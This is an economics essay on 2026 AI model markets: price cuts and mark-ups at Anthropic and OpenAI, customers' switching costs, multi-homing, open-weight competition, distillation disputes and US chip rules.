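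These figures track the lowest price for a given result from any provider. The cheapest model often comes from a different company than before, and many of the cheapest models are open-weight, so the figures don't show that any one company cut its price 1,000-fold. A customer who stays with the same provider sees a much smaller fall in price.

Falling prices for a given level of quality do not mean that people pay less per token. During 2025, the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. As models of a given quality became cheaper, customers moved to better ones. The median token in January 2025 came from a model scoring 0.30 on a combined benchmark index, and by the end of the year the median score was 0.44.

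By October 2026, the average cost per token on Vercel's gateway had fallen to 43 percent of its April level, according to figures Woolf reproduces. Not all of the drop came from price cuts, because many customers had switched to DeepSeek's cheap models during those months.

Customers who want the best model available have gained less. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 when Anthropic released it in June, twice what Opus 5 cost in July. Demirer and colleagues also found that a model's price rose by about 4 percent for each extra point on the 100-point benchmark index, so a model that scored 20 points higher cost about twice as much. Such premiums matter less when they fade quickly, as they did in September. Woolf considers GPT-6.1 Sol about as good as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 26 days earlier. The agent's request in the example costs 15.8 cents with Astra and 2.2 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol.

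Most customers don't buy the best model. In December 2025, at least 90 percent of OpenRouter's tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7. A high price at the frontier therefore affects a minority of use, though that minority may include work for which people have no good substitute.

### Rising bills and cheap subscriptions

Total spending on Vercel's gateway rose even as the cost per token fell. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, although Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took away about $600 million. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean higher prices, because a company that used to ask a model for one function and now asks it for a whole program will pay more and may still get a bargain.

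The $600 million also understates the effect of the price cuts. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 only eight days before the quarter ended, so its lower price had little time to reduce revenue. The fourth-quarter accounts will show more clearly how much the cuts cost Anthropic and whether additional use made up for the loss.

Subscriptions can be far cheaper than the API for heavy users. A Claude Pro subscription costs $20 a month, and the larger Max plans cost $100 or $200, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors. Suppose a programmer's agent, using Opus 5.5, makes 100 of the requests described above on each of a month's 21 working days. Each request costs about 4.4 cents through the API, so the month would cost about $92. If the Pro plan's limits allowed that much use, she would save about $72 by subscribing.

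This discount does not necessarily mean that Anthropic is selling below cost. At the average mark-up of 85 percent, $92 of API use costs Anthropic about $14 in computing, which the $20 subscription would cover. Anthropic would lose money on computing only if she used more than about $133 worth at API prices. The real limit is probably higher, because the average includes subscribers, who get more tokens for their money than API customers do.

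Subscriptions also let a company raise its price without changing its price list. If it halves the use included in a $20 plan, each token costs a heavy user twice as much. Requests within the limit add nothing to the bill, but a customer who continues past it pays a metered rate. Businesses often pay metered rates from the start. Sacra reports that Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan costs $20 per employee a month, plus API rates for all use. Larger customers can negotiate discounts in return for a minimum commitment.

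According to Sacra, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from metered use in the first nine months of 2026, or 79 percent of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. A cheap subscription may therefore work mainly as an introduction to a more expensive service.

### Competition, below-cost pricing or falling costs

The price cuts could result from competition, from selling below cost to win customers, or from cheaper computing. The 80 percent cut to GPT-5.6 Luna is the most revealing, because OpenAI made it only 34 days after announcing the model. If computing costs hardly changed in that time and the new price covers them, at least 80 percent of the original price was mark-up. Otherwise, OpenAI either found a much cheaper way to run the model or now sells it at a loss.

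Competition explains the timing well. OpenAI published a chart comparing models by quality and cost per task, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro without the price cut. Eleven days later, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's temporary price permanent. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic announced cheaper models on the same day, and a week after that OpenAI matched Anthropic's discount on cached input. A company without serious rivals would not have needed to respond this way.

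Costs have clearly fallen as well. Woolf reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, it attributed the lower price to the new model needing less computing to run than Opus 5. Woolf also doubts that competition alone would lead a company to cut a price by 80 percent. But falling costs don't rule out monopoly, because a monopolist also charges less when its costs fall. If demand has a constant elasticity of 1.5, a monopolist's most profitable price is three times its marginal cost. When the marginal cost of an answer drops from 1 cent to 0.2 cents, it will cut the price from 3 cents to 0.6 cents. The price falls by 80 percent, but the mark-up is still two thirds of the price.

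Prices that fall in step with costs are weaker evidence of competition than a shrinking mark-up would be. Anthropic's mark-up grew from about 12 to 85 percent in the year before the summer cuts, so the company kept much of the benefit of lower costs. It spent most of that money on research, and some of the increase may reflect a better product, but strong price competition would have forced it to pass more of the savings on to customers.

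Whether prices are below cost depends on which cost we mean. On average, both companies charge more than it costs to serve their customers, so neither loses money on each additional sale. But OpenAI's prices don't come close to covering its research. In the first quarter of 2026, it would have needed $15.0 billion in revenue to break even, 2.6 times what it received. It could break even by raising prices 2.6-fold, if no customers left, or by selling about five times as much at the same prices and mark-up while holding its other spending constant.

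OpenAI appears to be counting on growth, but its other spending won't stay constant. 龙 reports that OpenAI expects to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. Investors are therefore paying for part of what customers receive, and Timcke is right that such prices may not last. If investors stop funding these losses, OpenAI will have to charge more, do less research or find other income. How much more it could charge would depend on its rivals, and Anthropic's mark-up leaves Anthropic plenty of room to undercut an increase.

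The accounts and price cuts are consistent with a market in which costs are falling quickly and competition forces companies to pass on a good part of the savings, especially on cheaper models. They don't show lasting monopoly profits, since Anthropic has reported only one recent quarter with an operating profit and OpenAI is losing billions. But Anthropic's mark-up would produce very large profits if the company could spend less on research without losing customers.

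## Measuring what it costs customers to switch provider

Anthropic can keep its high mark-up only while its customers stay. Some stay because they prefer its models, but others may stay because of switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in moving to another provider. If switching costs are high, a company can win customers with a low price and raise it once they depend on the product. Timcke suspects AI companies will do this.

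### The two-period model

The economist Paul Klemperer worked out how switching costs affect prices, and later surveyed the subject with Joseph Farrell. In the simplest version of their model, two identical sellers compete for a customer who needs a service for two years. Serving the customer costs a seller c a year, and changing seller after the first year costs the customer s. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar received next year.

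It is easiest to start with the second year. The rival will go as low as c to win the customer, so leaving would cost the customer c + s in total. The current seller can charge that much and make a profit of s. In the first year, both sellers know that whoever wins the customer will earn this profit later, and that it is worth δs today. They undercut each other until they have given all of it away:

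first-year price = c − δs

second-year price = c + s

Suppose a company wants a model to answer its customers' emails. Serving the company costs $100,000 a year. Moving to another provider would occupy two engineers for three weeks at $5,000 a week each, so s is $30,000. With a discount factor of 0.9:

| | First year | Second year | Value today of both payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $100,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
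| Switching cost of $30,000 | $73,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 |

The company pays 30 percent above cost in the second year, but it received an equal amount beforehand, so over the two years it is no worse off than if it could switch for free.

An outsider who sees a low first-year price of $73,000 can't tell whether serving the company costs $100,000 and the price will soon rise to $130,000, or serving it costs $73,000 and the price will stay the same. The price cuts of 2026 pose the same problem, although Anthropic and OpenAI still charge more, on average, than it costs to serve their customers.

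A provider can also benefit from a customer's $30,000 switching cost without raising its price. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that switching costs give a provider less reason to fix faults in its model, because a customer who discovers them can't credibly threaten to leave.

### When customers do not get the money back

Customers who arrive late may miss the first-year discount. Suppose two sellers have 900 old customers each, and nobody else sells the service. It is worth $130,000 a year to every customer and costs $100,000 a year per customer to supply. Each seller has to charge all its customers the same price. Then 100 new customers appear. At $130,000, a seller makes a profit of $27 million from its old customers. If it cut the price to $120,000 and won every newcomer, it would make $20,000 from each of 1,000 customers, or $20 million. No price below $127,000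 is worth offering, so the newcomers pay almost as much as the old customers without having had a cheap first year. The problem disappears if sellers can offer discounts to new customers only. AI companies publish one API price list for everyone, but they negotiate with large buyers.

Buyers who look only at this year's price can lose too. Suppose only one seller's product is hard to leave, and its rivals charge $100,000 every year. A buyer who expects that seller to charge $130,000 in the second year will pay it at most $73,000 in the first. A buyer who doesn't look ahead will accept $99,000, which is $26,000 too much.

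The danger to the customer is greatest when a rival leaves the market. The second-year limit of $130,000 depends on another provider being willing to sell at $100,000. If none is, and the company's best remaining option is to hire people for $180,000, the seller can charge $180,000. The $27,000 first-year discount then offsets little more than a third of the later overcharge. Korinek and Vipra warn about this situation when they discuss markets that tip.

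A rival that stays in the market but has no spare chips also offers customers less protection. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out that a provider with limited computing capacity can find it very expensive to serve one more client, which ties that client to its current provider. If the rival would have to spend $120,000 to serve the company, the current seller can charge $150,000. This was a realistic concern in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra for chips at short notice.

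### When the seller also decides how easy it is to leave

So far s has been a fixed number, but in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let it depend on what the seller and the customer do. In their model, an established developer sets a licence fee and chooses how open to be, meaning how much information, how many tools and what rights to give firms that build on its model. A second firm, the deployer, adapts the model for its own users. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model.

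The deployer's engineers learn the quirks of the established model, which makes that model cheaper to adapt next time. They also learn from the tools and documentation that the developer publishes, some of which work just as well with the competitor's model.

In an invented example, a deployer would spend $50,000 to adapt either an established developer's model or a competitor's from scratch. The deployer's experience with the established developer's model cuts the cost of adapting its next version to $20,000, and the tools that developer has published cut the cost of adapting the competitor's model to $35,000. Switching therefore costs $15,000 more than staying. If the developer had published nothing, the difference would be $30,000, but the deployer might have built less on its model.

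Xu and colleagues find that the developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns that applies only to the established model:

| Strategy | Model-specific learning | Fee in the first period | Openness | Deployer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Leaves |
| Defend | Stronger | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays |

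Only Dominate resembles the two-period model, in which the customer gets a low price first and is locked in later. Under Defend, the deployer pays a high fee from the start and still stays, so a high price today doesn't prove that customers can leave easily.

In the model, a rule against lock-in can also backfire. If a government requires full openness, a developer that would have chosen Dominate may give up on keeping the deployer and charge the high Harvest fee. The deployer then invests less in the first period, and this loss can exceed the later benefit of being able to switch more easily. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with other models. A subsidy for using AI can backfire too, because the same developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

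### Reworking software for a new model

The best evidence on switching costs concerns the work of adapting software to a new model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those companies, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of additional engineering, 36 percent needed more than a month, and 13 percent found that the change took almost no effort.

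In 45 percent of cases, the company either had to rework the application because performance fell with the new model or went back to the old one. Engineers write prompts, tools and tests around how one model behaves, and a better model can behave differently. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that results vary most with the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. Box now tests models and harnesses in combination.

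Fine-tuning adds to the cost of switching, because the extra training doesn't carry over to another model. PayPal found that it had to repeat the work with each new model, so it decided to fine-tune less. In Xu and colleagues' terms, it chose to accumulate less of the knowledge that would tie it to one developer.

These figures probably overstate how hard it is to switch provider, since the survey covered changes of model, not provider. A company that moves from one Claude model to the next also has to rewrite prompts and repeat tests. Models go out of date within months, so a customer faces much of this work even if it never leaves Anthropic. If an upgrade takes four weeks and a move to OpenAI takes five, only the extra week is due to switching provider. But the figures could also understate the difficulty, since some companies may have kept their old model because replacing it looked too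 expensive.

### Contracts and committed spending

Contracts are the next best documented source of switching costs, but so far they do little to stop customers from leaving. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. According to Anthropic's prospectus, customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering large customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a non-cancellable minimum spend.

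Customers' contractual commitments appear in company accounts as "remaining performance obligations", which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) describes as deferred revenue plus amounts under non-cancelable contracts that the company has not yet counted as revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic's total rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Revenue grew faster, so the total fell from about twelve weeks of revenue at the second quarter's rate to about eleven weeks at the third quarter's.

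A spending commitment can still strongly discourage an individual customer from switching. Suppose a company has promised to spend $10 million this year and has used only $6 million. It owes the other $4 million whether or not it uses Claude, so a rival would have to offer the same work almost for free to win the business.

A company that has committed to a minimum purchase is freer to switch once it reaches that minimum. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, draws on reporting by The Information about three software firms that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their managers put Anthropic's discount at about 15 percent. Once a customer has used up its commitment, Anthropic ends the discount, and the customer has to sign a new contract or pay about 18 percent more per token. OpenAI gives customers the rest of the month and one more month to negotiate. Anthropic's terms push customers to commit again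 but also give them a reason to ask OpenAI for a quote.

Some large customers have switched providers. CodeRabbit, which reviews code and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought most of its model access from Anthropic in the spring of 2026 and from OpenAI by October. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

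Anthropic's most impressive figure for customer loyalty is its net revenue retention, which Rijo reports was about 900 percent in September. This means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then. The figure doesn't measure switching costs, because it would be the same if half of those customers had left and the other half were spending 18 times as much.

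### Subscriptions, clouds and stored data

The remaining sources of switching costs are plausible, but there is less evidence of how much they matter.

Parekh writes that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on a flat-rate Claude subscription. The programmer in an earlier example saved about $72 a month by subscribing instead of paying API prices. Under this rule, she would lose that saving if she chose an independent coding agent that let her change models. We don't know how many programmers gave up independent agents because of the rule.

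Cloud companies can make some models easier to buy than others. Demirer and colleagues found in December 2025 that only Google sold access to its Gemini models, whereas several clouds offered Claude. A company that already bought computing from Amazon could therefore add Claude to its existing account, but needed a new supplier for Gemini. It might also have to move data, for which cloud companies have charged fees. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) cites such ties to justify its model's assumption that each business customer depends on a single provider, even in a market with several.

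Agents may tie customers more closely to a provider, because they depend on more than the model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a survey, explains that each provider has its own format for the instructions a model uses to operate other software, so engineers have to write adapters when they switch. Some providers also store an agent's memory of earlier work, or keep a company's documents in a database that the agent can search by meaning. Moving all this takes time, and the survey concludes that switching can become harder even as tokens become cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* similarly notes that ordinary users can't easily move their chat histories to another chatbot. Neither paper measures these switching costs.

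### Common interfaces and routers

Other companies profit from making switching easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, lets a company keep using the same connection when it switches to another provider's model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* warns that the software around the standard still differs in how it handles log-ins and model choice.

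Routers go further by sending each request to whichever model suits it best. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, and that OpenRouter had 8 million users in May. Mills needed less than 30 seconds to start using a DeepSeek model through another router. A router makes it quick to send a request to another model, but the company still has to find out whether the answers are good enough, so this is consistent with the weeks of work in Marshall's survey. The co-founder of Tetrate, which sells automatic routing, told VentureBeat that its software cannot yet fully determine which model is right for which task.

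Routers also charge a fee. In 2025 OpenRouter added 5.5 percent when customers bought credit, or $5,500 on $100,000 of use. Whether the fee is worth paying depends on how well early competition works. If a router cuts the switching cost in the two-period example from $30,000 to $20,000, the second-year price falls to $120,000, but the first-year price rises to $82,000. The total stays the same, so the company gains nothing in return for the router's fee. The router does help customers who never got the early discount, such as late arrivals.

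*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* notes that completely free switching would bring back the problem with Bertrand competition, which is that providers would earn too little to stay in the market. Providers may need some difficulty in switching, or some difference between models, to pay for research.

### How many firms use several models

Multi-homing, or using several competing providers at the same time, should make it easier to leave one, because the customer already has a contract with another and has connected its software to it. Using Microsoft's records of individual firms, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of these firms relied on one model for more than 90 percent of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting,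 not dividing their work between models.

These records are a poor guide to competition between providers. Because Azure's customers mainly used OpenAI's models, many firms counted as multi-homing for using a large and a small model from the same developer. A firm that used one model on Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic could count as using only one model.

Later figures suggest that using several providers has become normal. In a chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), the share of enterprises that run at least three model families rises from 68 to 81 percent. Ramp's payment records also showed many businesses paying both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither source shows how firms divide their work among providers. But even a firm that sends only 5 percent of its requests to a second provider knows how that provider performs, and can threaten to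 switch to it when its main contract comes up for renewal.

### What happens when a better model appears

New models offer another test, because high switching costs should make customers slow to adopt a competitor's better or cheaper model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

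Customers quickly adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks. But they did not abandon competing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its own predecessor, as Demirer and colleagues also found. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook every model in Fradkin's comparison, yet use of the others did not visibly fall, so customers seem to have used it for new work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not visibly displace its rivals either, though Google was limiting how much people could use it.

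Fradkin also found that popular apps used a mixture of models. In two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used most, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek and other models were also heavily used. This is weaker evidence of multi-homing than it appears, because an app's users can favour different models even if each person only ever uses one.

Claude kept many customers even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9 percent against 60.4). Changing models on OpenRouter is technically easy. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, or that customers stayed because of its brand or because their coding tools worked especially well with it. Only the fit with coding tools is clearly a switching cost. Comparing new customers with existing ones could help separate these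 explanations. If new customers chose Claude just as often, existing customers probably stayed because they preferred it. Fradkin's data can't support this comparison because they cover only the total use of each model.

The same difficulty arises in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, which cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025. In that study, closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open-weight models cost $0.23 and performed about 90 percent as well. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs, but the 10 percent performance gap could matter a great deal for difficult work. The paper also calls the switching costs surmountable, and open-weight models have since come to handle most of OpenRouter's tokens, which supports that view.

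### How much a provider could overcharge

We can use the invented cost of $30,000 per application to estimate roughly how much cheaper a rival must be to justify switching. According to Sacra, 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year brought Anthropic $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. If such a customer runs ten applications like the email system, moving them all would cost $300,000, or 14 percent of a year's spending. If it expects to stay with the new provider for two years, it would recover this cost if the new provider were about 7 percent cheaper.

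Even the full 14 percent overcharge would explain little of Anthropic's mark-up. If its prices were 14 percent lower and its costs the same, the mark-up would fall from 85 to 83 percent. If each switch cost three times as much, removing the whole overcharge would still leave a mark-up of about 75 percent. The rest must have another cause, such as customers believing Anthropic's models are better.

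Small companies with custom software are more exposed to high prices. A firm that spends $20,000 a year on one such application would need $30,000 to move it to another provider, so over two years its current provider could charge up to $30,000 more than a rival before switching would save the firm money. A person who only asks a chatbot questions can try another one in a minute and loses little more than her chat history.

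## Checking whether customers have alternatives to the leading closed models

Customers benefit from being able to leave a provider only if somebody else sells a good enough model for less. The leading closed labs compete with one another, but three or four sellers can all keep their prices well above marginal cost. Open-weight models also limit prices, because a developer that has published a model's parameters has little control over who sells it.

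### How hosts compete to sell the same model

Hosts of the same open-weight model can undercut each other until the price is just above the cost of computing, since none has to recover the cost of training it. OpenRouter's records show uneven competition of this kind. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each, but 137 with only one. Weighted by use, a host's price changed in about one week in ten for an open-weight model and about one in a hundred for a closed model.

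Hosts of the same open-weight model often charged very different prices, with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 times the average price for some models. Faster hosts charged more, and hosts can cut costs by running the model at lower numerical precision or accepting shorter texts. Demirer and colleagues still found the spread surprisingly large. Customers can get a price near cost by comparing hosts, but may otherwise pay several times as much.

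### How large the discount is

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, taking account of benchmark scores, age and other features. They estimated that being open-weight lowers the natural logarithm of a model's price by about 2, which means:

open-weight price / closed price = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

An open-weight model cost about 87 percent less than a closed model with the same score, or $1.35 where the closed model cost $10. Other versions of the calculation gave discounts of 85 to 91 percent.

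Simple questions now cost very little. Woolf reports that DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At those prices, the programmer could ask a thousand questions like the one about her Python list for 24 cents. The same thousand would cost 38 cents with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and about $30 with Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's cheapest model is now priced close to the open-weight model, while the most capable closed models still cost far more.

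The discount was also much smaller for the best open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its price as $2 and $10, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55, Opus 5.5 at 58, and GPT-6 Astra, which cost five times as much as Kimi, at 53. So the discount ranged from zero to 80 percent, depending on which closed model the customer would otherwise have bought.

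Moonshot announced that price on October 23, twelve days before it published the parameters, so no other host could undercut it at the time. Kimi is also expensive to run. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the new model is similar in size to its predecessor, which had 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times what a 32-gigabyte laptop has. Most customers can't run such a model themselves, so they depend on competition between hosts to keep its price down.

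### Why the open-weight share was low in 2025 and rose in 2026

With a discount of almost 90 percent, we might expect open-weight models to take most of the market. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens instead rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August and fell back to 25 percent by December, when many customers were using a cheap closed coding model from xAI. (The introduction to Demirer and colleagues' paper says the share stayed below 30 percent all year, which contradicts their own August figure.)

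Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or that customers may worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar brands. Unreliable hosts and the cost of reworking software could also have discouraged customers. The share rose very quickly in 2026, which helps to distinguish between these explanations.

Use of open-weight models rose fastest on Vercel's gateway, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports a similar rise among business customers of the data company Databricks.

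| Where and when | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, first week of December 2025 | 31% | not given | OpenRouter |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over a quarter | OpenRouter |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | not given | Vercel |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| Vercel, October report | over 70% | not given | heise online |
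| Databricks, July 2026 | 7.3% | not given | Blake |
| Databricks, November 2026 | 30.9% | not given | Blake |

Brand loyalty and switching costs rarely disappear within a few months, so I think the main obstacle in 2025 was that open-weight models weren't good enough for the work customers wanted. OpenRouter gives a similar explanation. At the start of 2026, only a few labs had models that worked well as agents, and open-weight models began to do so later that year.

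Hosting by familiar companies may also have eased concerns about trust. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and they supply 83 percent of its open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). But a business that doesn't want to send its documents to China can run Chinese models through an American host such as Databricks, which offers models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, the developer of GLM.

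Token counts overstate the change. Accounts that behave like agents sent 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made only 21 percent of the requests, so a few heavy users can shift the total substantially. The Databricks share covers only models that Databricks hosts and excludes requests it passes on to other companies. Open-weight models' share of spending is lower but also rising. On Vercel's gateway in August, tokens from closed models still cost nearly eight times as much on average as tokens from open-weight models.

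凤凰网科技 reports that customers' move to open-weight models accounted for 28 percent of the fall in OpenRouter's average price between January and late November. Reusing stored text accounted for 33 percent. These figures exclude what customers of closed models saved because open-weight rivals held prices down.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

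Other estimates for 2026 are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts open models' average lag since January at four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag reached almost ten months in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months by the middle of 2026. These figures don't fit Grogan's March 2026 claim that open models had reached frontier performance, although they show the gap narrowing.

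The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones, which would make the models look better than they are on new work. The lag also varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated a longer lag for computer security than Raschka found for general ability.

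A steady lag affects some customers much more than others. In the earlier example, a lone provider could charge up to $60 for a task, or up to $8 once an open-weight model could do it. Suppose a customer needs the task every month for two years, starting when the first closed model can do it. With a three-month lag, the price limit is $60 for three months and $8 for the other 21, an average of $14.50. With a six-month lag, the average is $21. A customer who always needs the newest model faces the $60 limit for the whole two years, unless another closed lab offers an equally good model.

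Most people who want public knowledge don't need the newest model. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's users chose weaker models for translation (average benchmark score 0.32) and trivia (0.37) than for programming (0.51). A person asking why a Python list keeps its old items loses nothing by using an open-weight model that is three months behind.

A security team has more reason to worry, because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw first. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open-weight developers as always catching up while the best closed models become capable of more valuable tasks. If progress speeds up, a constant four-month lag will mean a growing difference in ability.

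### Who pays for models that anyone can sell

Competition between hosts keeps prices low, but it also makes it hard for the developer to recover its costs. If a developer spends $500 million training a model and other hosts sell access to it for little more than the cost of computing, those hosts' customers contribute nothing to the $500 million unless the licence requires a payment. Developers of open-weight models therefore need another source of money.

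Some developers have a parent company with other income. DeepSeek came out of the research lab of High-Flyer Capital, an investment firm, and Alibaba and Amazon both sell cloud computing. If a free model brings a cloud company an extra $2 billion of business at a 30 percent profit margin, the company earns $600 million, enough to pay for the training in the example. But customers can run the same model on a rival's chips, so the company can't be sure of getting the business.

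Moonshot sells access to its own models, including a version of Kimi that runs two to three times faster for about twice the price. It was also the only seller for the twelve days before it published the parameters. A longer wait would earn it more but weaken the limit on prices. If every open-weight developer held its parameters back for three more months, a three-month lag would become six, and the average limit in the two-year example would rise from $14.50 to $21. The increase could be smaller in practice, because developers would still compete with the closed labs while they waited.

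Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing the parameters. Keeping its best model closed is financially attractive to a company because it doesn't have to share the sales with other hosts. Customers still gain another seller, but only Alibaba and its partners can set the price, and Alibaba can raise it later.

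Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open-weight models for repetitive work, but argues that the models' long-term future is more a question of economics than ability, because new investment depends on revenue. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing their best models, the main fallback in December 2026 would have been Ergo, which was about six months behind. Amazon has slightly less reason to undercut Claude because it owns a stake in Anthropic.

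Ending future releases would not remove the models people already have. Grogan points out that a vendor can't withdraw downloaded weights by changing its access policy. Hosts could keep selling Kimi K3.1 Pro for years, and it would still limit what closed labs can charge for the tasks it does well. But its knowledge would become outdated, so to answer a question about software from 2028, it would need a public page to read or someone to pay for more training.

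### The dispute over distillation

One cheap way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the other company's research without repeating it. If closed labs could prevent this, open-weight models might fall further behind.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington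 sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one cause among several.

These terms are relevant to enclosure because the answers draw on public knowledge. They don't stop the programmer from repeating Claude's explanation of Python lists to a colleague, but they are meant to stop a rival from using many such explanations to build a cheaper source of them. The labs can reply that the rival is free to learn from the same public pages, and that it wants their answers because they spent money making a model that explains things well. Both points seem right to me. The terms protect an investment, and they may also keep prices higher by slowing competitors.

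In the Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) argues that Chinese progress doesn't depend on distillation. Chinese developers released no major flagship for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, so some people concluded that they had lost their shortcut. Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had already attributed the gains of its previous model, Kimi K3, to its own design changes.

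Raschka's figures give this argument some support. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the stronger defences did not make the lag grow. But Maier describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more reinforcement learning. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train K3, K3.1 Pro would have inherited the benefit. A Chinese model trained from scratch while the defences are in place will be a better test.

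### American chip rules

Chinese developers also need chips, and many had used Nvidia's in data centres outside China, which let them avoid importing the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

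The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each new model came out 64 days behind, open-weight customers would be about five months behind on average with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with a release every year. Other developers' releases would fill some of the gap, but many of those developers are Chinese and face the same rule.

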